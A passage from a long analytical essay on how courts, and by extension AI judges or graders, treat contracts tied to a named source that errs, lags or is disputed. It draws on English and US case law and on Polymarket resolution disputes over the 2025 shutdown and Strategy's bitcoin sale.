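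Suppose a grader's instructions award one point to answers that don't match the key and none to answers that do. Someone has evidently swapped the numbers, and the only sensible correction is to swap them back. Suppose instead that a market on when a bridge will open sets a deadline of "Friday 14 June" in a year when 14 June is a Thursday. The mistake is just as clear, but the drafter could have meant Thursday the 14th or Friday the 15th. If the bridge opened on Friday, the judge has no clear correction to make.

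A harsh result is not enough to show a mistake. A reader who was not at the negotiations can't tell whether a term that favours one side was given in exchange for a concession elsewhere or was a bad bargain. This helps to explain why the chalet tenants lost and Persimmon won. The tenants' charge turned out terribly, but someone could have agreed to it when inflation was high, whereas Chartbrook's reading would have been odd on the day the parties signed.

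If a document fails to record the deal, a party can ask for reformation, which English lawyers call rectification. Davis+Gilbert (2018), a New York law firm, explains that a party who brings outside evidence of a mistake is generally asking the court to make the contract match what the parties intended. A mutual mistake occurs when both sides agree on one thing but sign a document with different terms. The court may then consider drafts and letters that it would ignore when interpreting the text. The developer in the New York land case had sued to enforce its contract, not to reform it.

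These corrections apply to the parties' own words. The teacher wrote or chose the answer key for her quiz, so "Sydney" can reasonably count as a slip in her instructions. The corrections fit the Eastport market less well, because its drafter wrote exactly what he meant and the transport department's status page later went stale. Courts have separate rules for mistakes by a third party named in a contract.

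In *Arnold*, Lord Neuberger said that if something happens that the parties plainly didn't contemplate, and it is clear what they would have intended, the court will give effect to that intention (quoted in Hill, 2023, *Interpretation / Construction of Contractual Clauses/terms*). That would cover the misprinted answer key, but probably not Eastport, where the traders wanted different things.

### Whose intent counts

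English courts try to establish what a reasonable person with the background available to both parties would have understood the contract to mean. In *Arnold* the Supreme Court listed what courts consider: the ordinary meaning of the clause, the rest of the document, its overall purpose, the facts known when the parties signed, and commercial common sense. Courts disregard evidence of what either party privately intended.

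An AI judge can therefore work out intent from material that both sides could have seen. A trader's sincere belief that she was betting on the bridge doesn't count by itself, but a title about whether the bridge will reopen may, because every trader saw it. The judge's own view of what would be fair doesn't count either. Neuberger warned judges against rewriting a contract "to assist an unwise party or to penalise an astute party", and the Eastport trader who noticed the department's slow updates was astute. If the slow updates were well known, a reasonable reader would have expected a delay.

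Shares in a prediction market also change hands, so many holders didn't help write the rules. English courts have faced this problem with company documents and shipping papers. In *Chartbrook*, Hoffmann cited a case about a company that managed a block of flats. Anyone could read the company's articles of association in a public register, so the court refused to interpret them using facts that only the original signatories knew. By the same reasoning, a private message from a market's creator shouldn't affect the ruling, even if it makes the creator's intent clear.

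Hoffmann contrasted this objective test with French law, which treats the parties' intentions as a question of psychological fact and admits any evidence of them. The French approach may suit the geography quiz better, since a grader unsure what the teacher wanted can ask her.

### What courts have that an AI judge may lack

Courts developed the rules of interpretation in a system with safeguards against mistakes. Each side in these cases had a lawyer who looked for weaknesses in the other's reading, and the judges published their reasons. Higher courts reversed the lower courts' decisions in the land case, the turbine case and the dispute over the flats. A grader that marks thousands of answers usually hears from neither side, and often nobody reviews its decisions.

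An AI judge may lack safeguards that courts of both schools had, which affects how far it can borrow from either. The New York court distrusted outside evidence even though lawyers could challenge it. A model that searches the web for context may find pages written by people with a financial stake in the outcome, and no opponent will be there to point this out. But Hoffmann defended the English rule against using negotiations partly because rectification was available as a "safety net" for people whom the rule treated unfairly. An AI judge that follows the letter is stricter than the courts it imitates if nobody can get an instruction corrected.

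## What do courts do when the person or index named in a contract is wrong?

If two parties agree to accept someone else's decision, courts usually hold them to it even when the decision is wrong, except in cases of fraud. English courts also refuse to enforce a decision if the person who made it did something other than what the parties asked. Many English contracts add an exception for manifest error, which is a mistake so obvious, and so plainly able to change the result, that no reasonable person would dispute it.

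### The quartermaster's distances

In January 1870 a contractor named Kihlberg agreed to haul supplies for the US government from the Kansas Pacific Railway to army posts in Kansas, Colorado, Texas, New Mexico and the Indian Territory. The government would pay him by weight and distance, and an army supply officer, the chief quartermaster for New Mexico, would determine the distances. The distances could not exceed the length of the usual route, but the contract set no minimum.

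That June, General Easton issued a list of distances for calculating the payments. The distances were shorter than the usual route, and even shorter than a straight line between the points, so anyone with a good map could have shown that the list was wrong. Kihlberg sued and lost in the Court of Claims, then lost again in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878).

Justice Harlan pointed out that the contract didn't say whether to measure distance in a straight line, along the contractors' usual road or along the road troops marched. The parties had given the quartermaster the power to set the distance as well as measure it, and Harlan thought they clearly meant the quartermaster's answer to be conclusive. He added that the government might never have signed without this clause and that litigation over distances could have ruined the contractor, but the parties' express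 agreement was enough without these reasons.

The quartermaster was partly a defining source, since he could choose which route to measure. But the distances he gave were shorter than a straight line, so they were wrong for all three possible routes. In this respect he was like Hart's official scorer, whose rulings are final but not infallible.

The Court recognized exceptions for fraud and for a mistake so gross that it "would necessarily imply bad faith" or show that the officer had not used his honest judgment. Under this test, the size of a mistake matters as evidence of whether the person who made it acted honestly. Harlan thought the discrepancy in Kihlberg's case was too small to suggest dishonesty.

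A judge applying this test in the Eastport market would follow the status page, because a page that goes stale over a weekend suggests slowness rather than bad faith. The league table that a gambler edited is different. An outsider committed that fraud, but the league's officials never made the decision the table shows, so there is no honest judgment to respect.

In *Sweeney v. United States* (1883), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to a refusal to certify. A contractor was to be paid for a wall only after an officer had inspected it and certified that it met the contract. The officer refused because he found the material and workmanship inadequate. The Court upheld his refusal, following Kihlberg's case, because the lower court had found no fraud or gross mistake. The Tradesports contract on a North Korean missile also depended on a confirmation that never came, but there the Department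 of Defense declined to comment. *Sweeney* supports accepting a source's negative answer, but it doesn't show that a judge should treat silence as one.

### Congress widens the exception

By the mid-twentieth century, the U.S. government's standard contract sent every factual dispute to the government's own contracting officer. A contractor could appeal to the head of the department, whose decision was "final and conclusive". In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Wunderlich* (1951), the builders of a dam had lost such an appeal to the Secretary of the Interior. The Court of Claims set aside his decision as "arbitrary," "capricious" and "grossly erroneous".

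The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Minton wrote that fraud was in essence the only exception, and he defined it as "conscious wrongdoing, an intention to cheat or be dishonest". An earlier decision had equated gross mistake implying bad faith with fraud, so he didn't treat such mistakes as a separate exception. He added that the builders had signed the contract voluntarily, and that Congress could change the standard if it was too narrow.

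Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Reed, wrote that the rule "makes a tyrant out of every contracting officer", including one who is incompetent or negligent. Justice Jackson accepted that parties may agree to let one of them decide their disputes, but he argued that anyone who bargains to be the judge of his own cause takes on an implied duty to do justice. He wrote that "men are more often bribed by their loyalties and ambitions than by money", and he would have let courts correct gross mistakes that came from carelessness, excessive zeal for the department or false information innocently supplied by subordinates.

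In May 1954, Congress sided with the dissenters by passing the Wunderlich Act. As it appears in the U.S. Code (2009), the Act prevents the government from using a contract clause to limit court review to cases of fraud. A department's decision is still final unless it is fraudulent, capricious, arbitrary, "so grossly erroneous as necessarily to imply bad faith", or "not supported by substantial evidence".

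The requirement of substantial evidence goes furthest beyond the Supreme Court's rule because it applies even when the official is honest. A decision can meet it without the court agreeing with the official. For example, if engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe to open and the transport department sides with the more cautious ones, the department has evidence for its view, even though a court might have sided with the others. A page that still reads "closed" because nobody has updated it has no such evidence behind it.

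Jackson's argument is most persuasive when the source belongs to one of the parties. Suppose a web-hosting company promises refunds for any outage shown on its own status page. An AI judge handling refund claims should be more suspicious of that page than of the Eastport transport department's, because the department has no money in the market.

### The inspector who used a better test

In England, many of these disputes concern expert determination, in which the parties appoint a specialist, such as an accountant or a cargo inspector, to settle a particular question. Courts used to reject an expert's answer if a mistake had affected it. They later decided that such an answer still binds the parties, because the parties agreed to accept it.

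In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading GmbH v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), an expert got a good answer using a different test method from the one the contract named. Petrotrade sold Veba 25,000 tonnes of gasoil, a fuel oil, for loading at Antwerp. The contract set a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre, to be tested by method D1298. It made an independent inspector's finding on quality "final and binding for both parties save fraud or manifest error". The inspectors used method D4052 instead and reported a density of 0.8750, just within the limit. According to *AIC Ltd v ITS Testing Services (UK) Ltd*, Veba had resold the oil to the Lebanese Ministry of Oil, and tests on arrival put the density above the maximum.

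Petrotrade had strong arguments for keeping the result. According to Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002), a ship insurer's note on the decision, both sides agreed that the inspectors' method was customary at Antwerp and was more modern and more accurate than the specified one. They also agreed that the samples would have passed the specified test.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that the result did not bind the buyers. Lord Justice Simon Brown wrote, "A mistake is one thing; a departure from instructions quite another." An expert who makes a mistake is still doing the job the parties agreed to, but they never agreed to accept the result of a different one. So once a departure is established, the court doesn't ask whether it changed the result. Simon Brown would have ignored only trivial departures that obviously could make no difference to either party. Lord Justice Dyson preferred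 to ask whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as enough to invalidate the result.

The sellers had asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial. The court refused, so the buyers could now try to prove that the oil was too dense.

The distinction can produce strange results. Suppose a contract pays according to the average price of bitcoin over 60 seconds. By analogy with *Veba*, a provider that averages over 50 seconds has departed from its instructions, so its figure doesn't bind, even if the correct average is almost identical. But a provider that uses the right 60 seconds and adds the prices incorrectly has made a mistake, so its figure binds unless the contract says otherwise. The analogy is loose, since an index provider usually takes no instructions from the people who bet on its index.

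*Veba* is more directly relevant to the AI judge, because people have appointed the judge to answer a question in a particular way. If it is instructed to rule by the transport department's page but relies on traffic cameras instead, it is doing what the inspectors did. The cameras may be more accurate, but a losing trader can object that nobody agreed to a ruling based on them. An AI judge therefore needs authority in its instructions to override its source, as the inspectors would have had if the parties had allowed "D1298 or any better method".

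### How obvious a mistake has to be

Parties can generally challenge an expert's answer for manifest error only if their contract allows it. Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* reports Lord Justice Phillips's explanation that if they simply agree to accept the answer, they cannot challenge it for a mistake, even an obvious one. They can still challenge it for fraud or if the expert materially departed from instructions.

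The usual definition of manifest error comes from *Veba*, where Simon Brown described such errors as "oversights and blunders so obvious", and so obviously capable of affecting the result, "as to admit of no difference of opinion". He didn't need the definition to decide the case, but later courts adopted it. The National Law Review's *English Court Clarifies Grounds for Challenge to Expert Determinations* describes a 2021 dispute between Flowgroup and Co-operative Energy in which the court did so. Flowgroup argued that an error was manifest if comparing the expert's answer with the correct one revealed it. Co-operative argued that the expert must have made a "howler". The court agreed with Co-operative, because under Flowgroup's test almost any wrong answer would qualify and disappointed parties would start again in court.

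Another common definition, from a 2008 case, is an error that is "obvious or easily demonstrable without extensive investigation". The error doesn't have to be visible on the face of the expert's decision. *Manifesting grounds for challenge* (Hanke, 2026) notes that courts may consider outside evidence and even sophisticated argument. It adds that the definitions are fairly easy to apply to arithmetic but harder when the expert had to interpret a contract.

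*WH Holding Limited v London Stadium LLP* (2026) was a dispute of that harder kind. West Ham United's owner had a 99-year agreement to use the stadium built for the London Olympics. If the club's main shareholders sold shares at a high enough price, the public body that held the head lease was due part of the proceeds. In 2021 a new investor bought 27% of the company and paid £18 million for an option to buy more shares. An expert included the £18 million when he calculated the amount due, which added £3.6 million to the bill. The contract made his determination final "in the absence of manifest error".

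A High Court judge found that the expert had made two manifest errors, but the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the expert's decision. CMS's *VAR*, a law firm's commentary on the judgment, explains that the appeal judges accepted that West Ham's reading might well be correct. The expert's reading was still arguable, because the contract defined a sale broadly and its purpose was to capture money that the shareholders received above a threshold. If an expert's reading is arguable, it isn't a manifest error, even if it later proves to be wrong.

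The Court of Appeal also said that a judge should first decide whether the expert was wrong, and only then whether the error was obvious. The court refused to limit such cases to a short hearing on the documents, and said that an error can still be manifest after a full trial. This fits awkwardly with the court's own test, which depends on how the error looks "after investigation limited in time and extent".

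A challenger can still succeed. Hanke contrasts the stadium case with *Nawaz-Khan v UAP Ltd*, also decided in 2026, where the judge held that an expert had ignored the "obvious" meaning of a clause and followed an "irrational" and "arithmetically incorrect" calculation.

The answer key that lists Sydney as Australia's capital contains a manifest error by any of these definitions, because anyone with an atlas can show the mistake in a minute and it plainly affects the mark. A key that marks down a defensible reading of a poem does not contain a manifest error, even if the grader is fairly sure that the reading is better than the key's. To find a manifest error, a judge must be able to say that no informed person could side with the source, not just that the source is probably wrong.

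Human judges can be wrong about whether an error is manifest. The High Court judge in the stadium case thought the expert's errors were manifest, but three more senior judges found the expert's reasoning arguable. An AI judge with the power to correct manifest errors could make the same mistake, especially if nobody reviews its rulings.

Suppose a dairy's contract sets the price of milk at a trade journal's price, with no exception for manifest error, and the journal misprints €0.41 as €4.10. If a court treated the journal like an appointed expert, the buyer might have to pay ten times the going rate. The buyer's better argument may be that €4.10 was never the journal's price. If the journal's staff assessed the price at €0.41 and a printer moved the decimal point, the printed figure is only faulty evidence of the assessment the parties agreed to use.

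### Pay now, argue later

A source's statement can also be final for one purpose and open to challenge for another. The UK Supreme Court's *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023) concerned a shop whose landlord charged the tenant a share of the building's running costs. Each year the landlord certified the total cost and the tenant's share, and the certificate was "conclusive" except for "manifest or mathematical error or fraud". Blacks, the tenant, refused to pay two years' charges, totalling £407,842.77, saying they were excessive and included work that the leases didn't cover.

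The landlord argued that the certificate settled what Blacks owed. The majority called this a "pay now, argue never" arrangement and thought a tenant would be unlikely to agree to it, since the landlord would be ruling on its own claim. The leases also let the tenant inspect the landlord's receipts and invoices for up to a year, which would be largely pointless if the tenant couldn't contest an arguable overcharge. Blacks argued that the certificate settled only the landlord's costs, not the tenant's share. But the clause expressly covered "the sum payable by the tenant", and Blacks's reading would let a tenant withhold payment during a long dispute.

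The Court chose, by four votes to one, an interpretation that neither side had proposed. Blacks had to pay the certified sum immediately unless it could show one of the listed errors or fraud, but could then sue to recover anything it didn't owe. The majority called this "pay now, argue later". Lord Briggs dissented because he thought the words plainly made the certificate conclusive, and that a landlord could sensibly insist on avoiding expensive litigation.

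This arrangement works well for grading. A model can mark thousands of quizzes by the answer key, release the marks the same day and flag the question about Australia. If the teacher corrects the key on Monday, the students who wrote Canberra regain the marks they lost, and the delay does them little harm.

Paying first and arguing later suits a blockchain market badly. Once the program has paid the holders of No shares in Eastport, they can withdraw the money, and the holders of Yes shares may not know who received it. A right to argue later is of little use if nobody can recover the payment. The first ruling is final in practice, so any challenge has to come before the payout.

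### When the source doesn't report

When the named source reports nothing, a court has no decision to enforce. Section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted in some form, covers this case for sales of goods. If the parties tied their price to a market or another standard that a third party was to set or record, and the third party didn't do so, the price is whatever is reasonable at the time for delivery. If the dairy's trade journal doesn't appear on the first of the month, the buyer still has to pay for the milk, and a court can work out a fair price from other publications.

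The rule applies only if the parties meant to have a contract even without the named source. If they meant to be bound only at that source's price, there is no contract, and the buyer must return any goods or pay their reasonable value. The official comment on the section contrasts an expert who grades cotton with a trusted expert who values a painting that has no market price. Another competent grader can grade the cotton instead, but the parties may have intended a sale of the painting only at that expert's valuation.

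The cotton grader is an evidential source, since the cotton has a grade no matter who examines it. The painting expert is closer to a defining source. A judge could apply the same distinction to a market whose source has stopped publishing. Other evidence can replace the missing page if the traders bet on whether a bridge would open, but not if they bet on what the page would show. In that case, cancelling the bets or splitting the payout may be the only fair result.

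Section 2-305 also lets one side cancel the contract or set a reasonable price itself if the price isn't set because of the other side's fault. So the dairy couldn't escape a bad bargain by persuading the journal to leave out the milk price.

But the section covers a price that nobody set or recorded, not one that somebody recorded wrongly. A journal that misprints the price as €4.10 has arguably still recorded one, so the buyer can be worse off than if the journal had printed no price.

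Parties can also agree in advance on what happens if the named decision-maker doesn't act. Kihlberg's contract provided for a board of survey to examine each delivery for missing or damaged goods. If he asked for a board in writing and the army failed to convene one, the contract treated everything as delivered in good condition. The army controlled whether the board met, so this rule prevented it from gaining by failing to convene one.

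### When Congress certifies the wrong text

American courts apply a stricter rule to statutes than to contracts. Before a bill goes to the president, the presiding officers of the House and the Senate sign a final copy, called the enrolled bill. Under the enrolled-bill rule, courts treat those signatures as conclusive proof that Congress passed that text.

The leading case is *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892). Importers who had paid duties under the Tariff Act of 1890 argued that the Act was void because the enrolled bill (the signed copy) left out a section that both houses had passed. The Supreme Court refused to let them use the records of Congress to contradict the enrolled bill. Harlan wrote the opinion, as he had in Kihlberg's case, and relied on the respect that courts owe to an equal branch of government.

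The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied the rule in a 2007 case brought by the consumer group Public Citizen. The Senate had passed a budget bill that limited Medicare's rental payments for certain medical equipment to 13 months. A clerk's error changed the figure to 36 months in the copy sent to the House, and the House passed that version. The copy the president signed had 13 months. The Constitution requires both houses to pass the same bill, but they had voted for different texts. The court held that the signed copy was conclusive and didn't consider evidence of what each house had passed.

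Neither decision allows an exception for manifest error, even one as obvious as a number that changes from 13 to 36 and back. An AI judge has little reason to copy this strictness, because Harlan was concerned with the relationship between courts and Congress, and an AI judge has no comparable relationship with a transport department or an answer key. A more practical justification does apply to AI judges. People need to be able to rely on a statute without searching the records of each vote, and traders who have read the same status page have a similar interest in not having to search for evidence against it.

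### The drought that the model missed

Insurance can also depend on a named source. An ordinary policy pays for the loss after someone inspects the damage. An index policy pays when a measurement or a model's output crosses an agreed threshold. This is faster and cheaper, but the index can miss a real disaster.

Malawi bought drought cover for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up by the African Union. The scheme's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought would affect. The rains failed, the government declared a national disaster in April 2016, and more than six million people needed food aid. The model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few to trigger a payout.

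Malawi was due nothing under the literal terms of the policy. But an investigation found that the model was set up for a slow-maturing maize, when many farmers had switched to a faster-maturing variety that needed rain at different times. African Risk Capacity corrected the crop setting and ran the model again, and the new result triggered a payment of about $8 million. Malawi received the money in January 2017, about nine months after it had declared the disaster.

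No court ordered this, so it isn't a precedent, and an insurer that wants governments to renew their policies has a commercial reason to be generous. The method of correction is still useful. African Risk Capacity found a specific false input, replaced it and used the model to determine the payment, rather than setting the model aside because everyone could see the drought. This kept the result within the kind of bargain Malawi had made. African Risk Capacity could do this because it controlled the model. An AI judge usually doesn't control its named source, but if it can identify the faulty entry, it can ask whoever maintains the source to correct it before anyone gets paid.

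## What happened when a betting market's source lagged behind events?

In two Polymarket disputes, traders correctly predicted an event but lost their money because official confirmation came after midnight. Under the rules of the first market, the outcome depended on when an agency would announce the event. Under the rules of the second, it depended on whether a company would sell any bitcoin by a certain date. The day after that date, Polymarket said confirmation of a sale also had to arrive by the deadline.

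### The end of the US government shutdown

Much of the US government closed on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed a law to fund it. Polymarket let traders bet on when the shutdown would end, with a separate contract for each date. President Trump signed a funding bill on the evening of 12 November. The same day, White House budget director Vought told agencies in *Reopening Departments and Agencies* (2025) that the new law "ends the shutdown" and that they should open their offices on 13 November. Bloomberg Government reported the order at 10:40 p.m. Washington time in *White House Orders Furloughed Workers to Return to Work Thursday* (2025), so traders could read it before midnight.

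Under the market's rules, as displayed by the data site Struct, the market would resolve to the first day on which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, "announces that the U.S. federal government is not shut down" for lack of funding. The date of the announcement would count even if OPM gave a later date for the reopening. For example, if OPM announced on 10 November that the government would reopen on the 11th, the answer would be 10 November. The rules named OPM's Operating Status page as the resolution source.

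On the evening of 12 November, OPM's page still carried a notice posted on 1 October, which read in part "Federal Government operations vary by agency" (OPM, 2025). The page changed on 13 November, according to *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025). The price of Yes for 12 November peaked at 97% shortly before Trump signed the bill, then fell to 72% by 11 p.m. and to 1% at midnight. As trading picked up, Polymarket added a large blue banner that told traders to "Read the rules" and explained that OPM's website, not the passage of the bill, would decide the outcome.

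ChainCatcher's *A $500,000 lesson* (2025) describes one trader on each side of the bet. YagsiTtocS, who had made nearly $400,000 on Polymarket since August, put more than $500,000 into Yes for 12 November at an average of about 60 cents. He kept buying after midnight and lost more than $500,000. The other trader, sargallot, usually traded about $200 at a time. He read the rules, guessed that OPM might be slow, and bought No at 7 cents while others were celebrating. He sold at 99 cents two minutes after midnight and made over $100,000.

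The reported sums cover different things. Squiffs and Capozzalo give $30 million over four days for the market on the exact date. Struct's figure of $613,000 covers a single contract. ChainCatcher's total of more than $100 million apparently includes related markets that used the same OPM page, such as Accrue's *When will the Government shutdown end?*, which lists $40.2 million of trading on ranges of dates.

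### Was 13 November the right answer?

The losing traders were right that the shutdown ended on 12 November. A signed law and a White House order made that evident, but the rules used the date of an announcement. The example about 10 and 11 November shows that the drafter knew the two dates could differ and chose the announcement date. The drafter was imagining an early announcement, but the rule isn't limited to early ones.

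If the market had been on the end of the shutdown itself, traders could have argued about whether that came on the 12th, when the president restored funding, or on the 13th, when offices reopened. Avoiding that argument is a sensible reason to name an announcement in the rule.

The traders had a better argument available. In *Employee Pay, Leave, Benefits, and Other Human Resources Programs*, a memo dated 12 November, OPM associate director Hinton (2025) told agencies' personnel chiefs that the president had signed legislation restoring their funding and that employees could return to duty. If OPM's announcement was the event, and the status page was only evidence of it, this memo might have counted. It isn't clear that the memo was public in time. Bogardus (2025) reported in *Post-shutdown guidance* that the administration released its memos on Wednesday the 12th and Thursday the 13th, but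 didn't say which came out on which day.

The ruling for 13 November still seems right, because the rules named one page to check for the announcement and the banner repeated this. But the memo makes the case closer than a price of 1% suggests, and a judge that checked only the status page would not have found the memo.

OPM's *Federal Government Operating Status in the Washington, DC, Area*, a status log the agency generated in March 2026, gives 11:00:01 p.m. on 12 November as the time when the shutdown notice was complete. This could mean that the notice came down an hour before midnight. But ChainCatcher reports that the page was unchanged when the date changed, and traders with large sums at stake were watching it. If the notice had disappeared at 11 p.m., the price collapse that followed would be hard to explain.

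The log doesn't show when somebody entered that time or what visitors to the page saw. It also lists no new notice until January 2026, so even if the old one came down at 11 p.m., OPM may not have posted anything announcing the end of the shutdown. An AI judge that consulted only the log months later could confidently give the wrong date. When a market depends on what a page shows, the judge needs a dated copy of the page from around the deadline.

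### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owns more bitcoin than any other company and had not disclosed a sale since 2022. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates. According to the rule quoted in Cross (2026), *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, each contract paid Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the date in the contract's title, and No otherwise. The main source was information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers), with a consensus of credible reporting as the secondary source.

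A few days before the end of May, Strategy moved about $30 million of bitcoin to an account at the exchange Coinbase. This made some traders suspicious, but a company can move coins to an exchange without selling them. Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a regulatory filing released on Monday 1 June, showed that the company had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The filing covered sales only up to 4 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, so the sale took place at least 7 hours and 59 minutes before the deadline.

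Events then moved quickly:

- By 8:09 a.m. on 1 June, the filing was in the news, as The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) shows.
- The price of Yes on the May contract rose from about 10% to about 80%. One buyer took roughly 700,000 shares at around 76 cents each, according to the crypto firm Galaxy (2026), which held Yes shares itself.
- At 1 p.m., Polymarket posted a clarification. It stated that none of the listed sources had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and added: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."
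- Within seconds, Yes fell below 1 cent.

Traders proposed No twice, and others disputed it each time, which sent the question to UMA's token holders. On 3 June, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The contracts with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December paid Yes without a dispute.

The reported volumes for this market are harder to reconcile. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) gives more than $60 million for the May contract while the vote was pending. Cross gives $175.2 million and Galaxy $301 million, but both also describe the market as a series, and neither gives a separate figure for the May contract. Trading continued during the dispute, which may explain part of the difference. Volume also counts a share each time it changes hands,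 so it overstates the amount at stake in the ruling. Galaxy's share count is a better guide. On the afternoon of 3 June, the ten largest holders on each side had about 120 million shares.

### The traders' case and the platform's

The traders mainly argued that the rule set a deadline for the sale, not for news of it. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes 0xDinosaur, who had paid about $35,000 for 49,695 Yes shares, as writing that "a filing date and a transaction date are different things". He argued that if Polymarket required disclosure by 31 May, it should have stated this in the rules.

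The wording supports him. "Sells" refers to the sale itself, not a report of it, and the rules listed several sources that could each confirm it, which suggests that the sources were meant as evidence of the sale. Similarly, if a competition accepts entries posted by Friday, an entry postmarked Friday is valid even if it arrives on Monday, and the organizers can't then announce that they meant entries received by Friday.

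Another trader, willo2, said he lost $500,000, mostly on shares he bought after reading the filing. He argued that if confirmation had been due by 31 May, Polymarket would have closed the market that night. This argument is weaker, because Polymarket stops trading when a market resolves, and nobody had yet resolved this one. He also suspected the platform of waiting for the filing so that insiders could sell to newcomers, but he based this on the timing.

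The price is better evidence of how traders understood the rule. Yes still cost about 10 cents on the morning of 1 June, hours after the deadline, so some traders evidently thought that later proof could count. But the price reached only about 80 cents once the filing had removed any doubt about the sale, so the remaining doubt must have been mostly about the ruling. *Polymarket's $118M Strategy Bitcoin-Sale Bet Triggers Community Dispute After 'No' Resolution*, from the exchange MEXC, reports that Polymarket had said it would give any necessary clarification by 1 p.m. Someone who paid 76 cents for a share in an event that had already happened had some reason to wonder whether it would pay out.

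Polymarket didn't publicly defend its decision beyond the clarification, so the fuller case for No comes from traders on that side. They argued that there was no public evidence of a sale on 31 May, so there was no basis for resolving the market Yes. Galaxy accepts that someone could hold this view in good faith, but points out that it wasn't in the original rules.

The argument addresses a real problem, because a market can't wait for evidence forever. If Strategy had not disclosed the sale until August, Polymarket could not reasonably have kept everyone's money until then. This justifies a cut-off when the market resolves, or a few days after the deadline, but not at the deadline itself. Under the clarification, a sale at 11:58 p.m. on May 31 would count only if someone confirmed it within a minute, so the contract would not cover the whole of May, despite its title. Here the proof arrived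 the next morning, before anyone had been paid.

Custom might offer the platform a better defence. Galaxy reports that UMA's voters rely on precedents recorded in community archives and chat threads that most traders have never seen. If earlier markets had always required confirmation by the deadline, experienced traders might have bought No for that reason. But under Lord Hoffmann's reasoning about documents that strangers rely on, background known to a few insiders shouldn't bind a buyer who has only the published rules. Galaxy also doesn't identify a precedent that settled this point.

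The June contract's result doesn't help either side much. The company had sold bitcoin and confirmed the sale before 30 June, so the answer was Yes on both readings. The result does show that nobody disputed the sale itself.

### Clarifications issued after trading has begun

Polymarket allows clarifications to a market's rules because drafters can't foresee everything. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) gives the example of a market on whether a candidate will win an election, where the candidate drops out and the rules don't cover it. A clarification tells everyone how the market will treat the withdrawal. Clarifications can also define a vague term. According to the Polymarket Guide, traders in one market disagreed about whether Mike Waltz counted as a cabinet member, and Polymarket limited the term to people on the White House's official list.

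Some clarifications also specify how the market should resolve. In January 2025, traders disputed a market on whether the United States would ban TikTok. Polymarket stated in its clarification that a ban had taken effect and that the market should therefore resolve to Yes.

A clarification is formally only advice, which Polymarket asks UMA's voters to consider before they decide. In practice, they follow it. UMA wrote in March 2025 that its voters had never gone against a clarification, and Galaxy reported the same in June 2026. Voters lose tokens if they vote for the losing side, so each has a reason to follow a clarification they expect everyone else to follow. The 98.6% vote against Strategy's Yes holders is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought the original rule meant. Before the vote ended, willo2 said voters were "forced to ratify" the outcome.

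Another market from May 2026 suggests how much difference a clarification can make, although its source wasn't late. Traders bet on whether a suicide note by the financier Jeffrey Epstein would become public by 8 May. A judge released a purported note on 6 May, but there was a dispute over whether reporters had credibly attributed it to Epstein. According to the blog post *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* (2026), UMA's voters first backed Yes. Polymarket then clarified that the articles cited as proof had not directly authenticated the note. A second vote went to No, and several voters gave the clarification as their reason. The blogger had bet on the losing side. The voters may also have been persuaded by the point about authentication, since the rules did require credible reporting that Epstein wrote the note.

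### A condition in the rules and a condition added later

A judge that applied the original rules literally would have ruled against the Yes holders in the shutdown market and for them in the Strategy market. Applying the rules literally therefore doesn't always mean ruling in line with the late source. In the Strategy case, the judge wouldn't have needed to override the source, because the company's filing confirmed the sale and the rules didn't require the filing to arrive by 31 May.

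Traders in the shutdown market could allow for OPM's delay because the condition was in the rules from the start. A ruling for 12 November would have taken money from sargallot, who had read those rules correctly, and given it to people who hadn't. The Strategy market's page, by contrast, didn't mention the confirmation requirement until 1 p.m. on 1 June. One trader had taken the risk that Strategy wouldn't sell, and it did sell. According to The Defiant, he had bet $19,610 on Yes at about 11 cents and stood to collect about $200,000.

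Polymarket added both the banner and the clarification while people were trading, so timing alone doesn't make one fair and the other unfair. The banner repeated an existing condition. To check whether new text changes the bet, an AI judge can decide the case on the original rules first, then decide it again with the new text. The new text fills a gap if the original rules gave no clear answer, as when a candidate drops out, but Polymarket has changed the bet if the new text reverses a clear answer.

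The Strategy clarification fails this test, and it is hard to reconcile with Polymarket's own promise that clarifications won't change a question's fundamental intent. An AI judge in that position has two conflicting instructions from the same platform. The earlier instruction should take priority, because traders had staked money on it and the platform had promised not to alter it in this way. But if the judge's operator has told it to treat every clarification as binding, it has no authority to choose the earlier instruction and can only report the conflict before the market pays out.

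Galaxy proposes labeling each market as event-based or confirmation-based when it opens, stating what counts as proof, and forbidding later changes to that standard. This would have settled the Strategy dispute in advance. It would still allow clarifications about a candidate who drops out, since those don't change what counts as proof.

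## What happened when the source was tampered with or its authority was disputed?

The information from OPM and Strategy was late but accurate. In three other Polymarket disputes, traders had reason to think the source's information was false. Someone made an unauthorized edit to a war map, someone apparently heated an airport thermometer, and an electoral council aligned with a president declared him the winner.

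### The map of Myrnohrad

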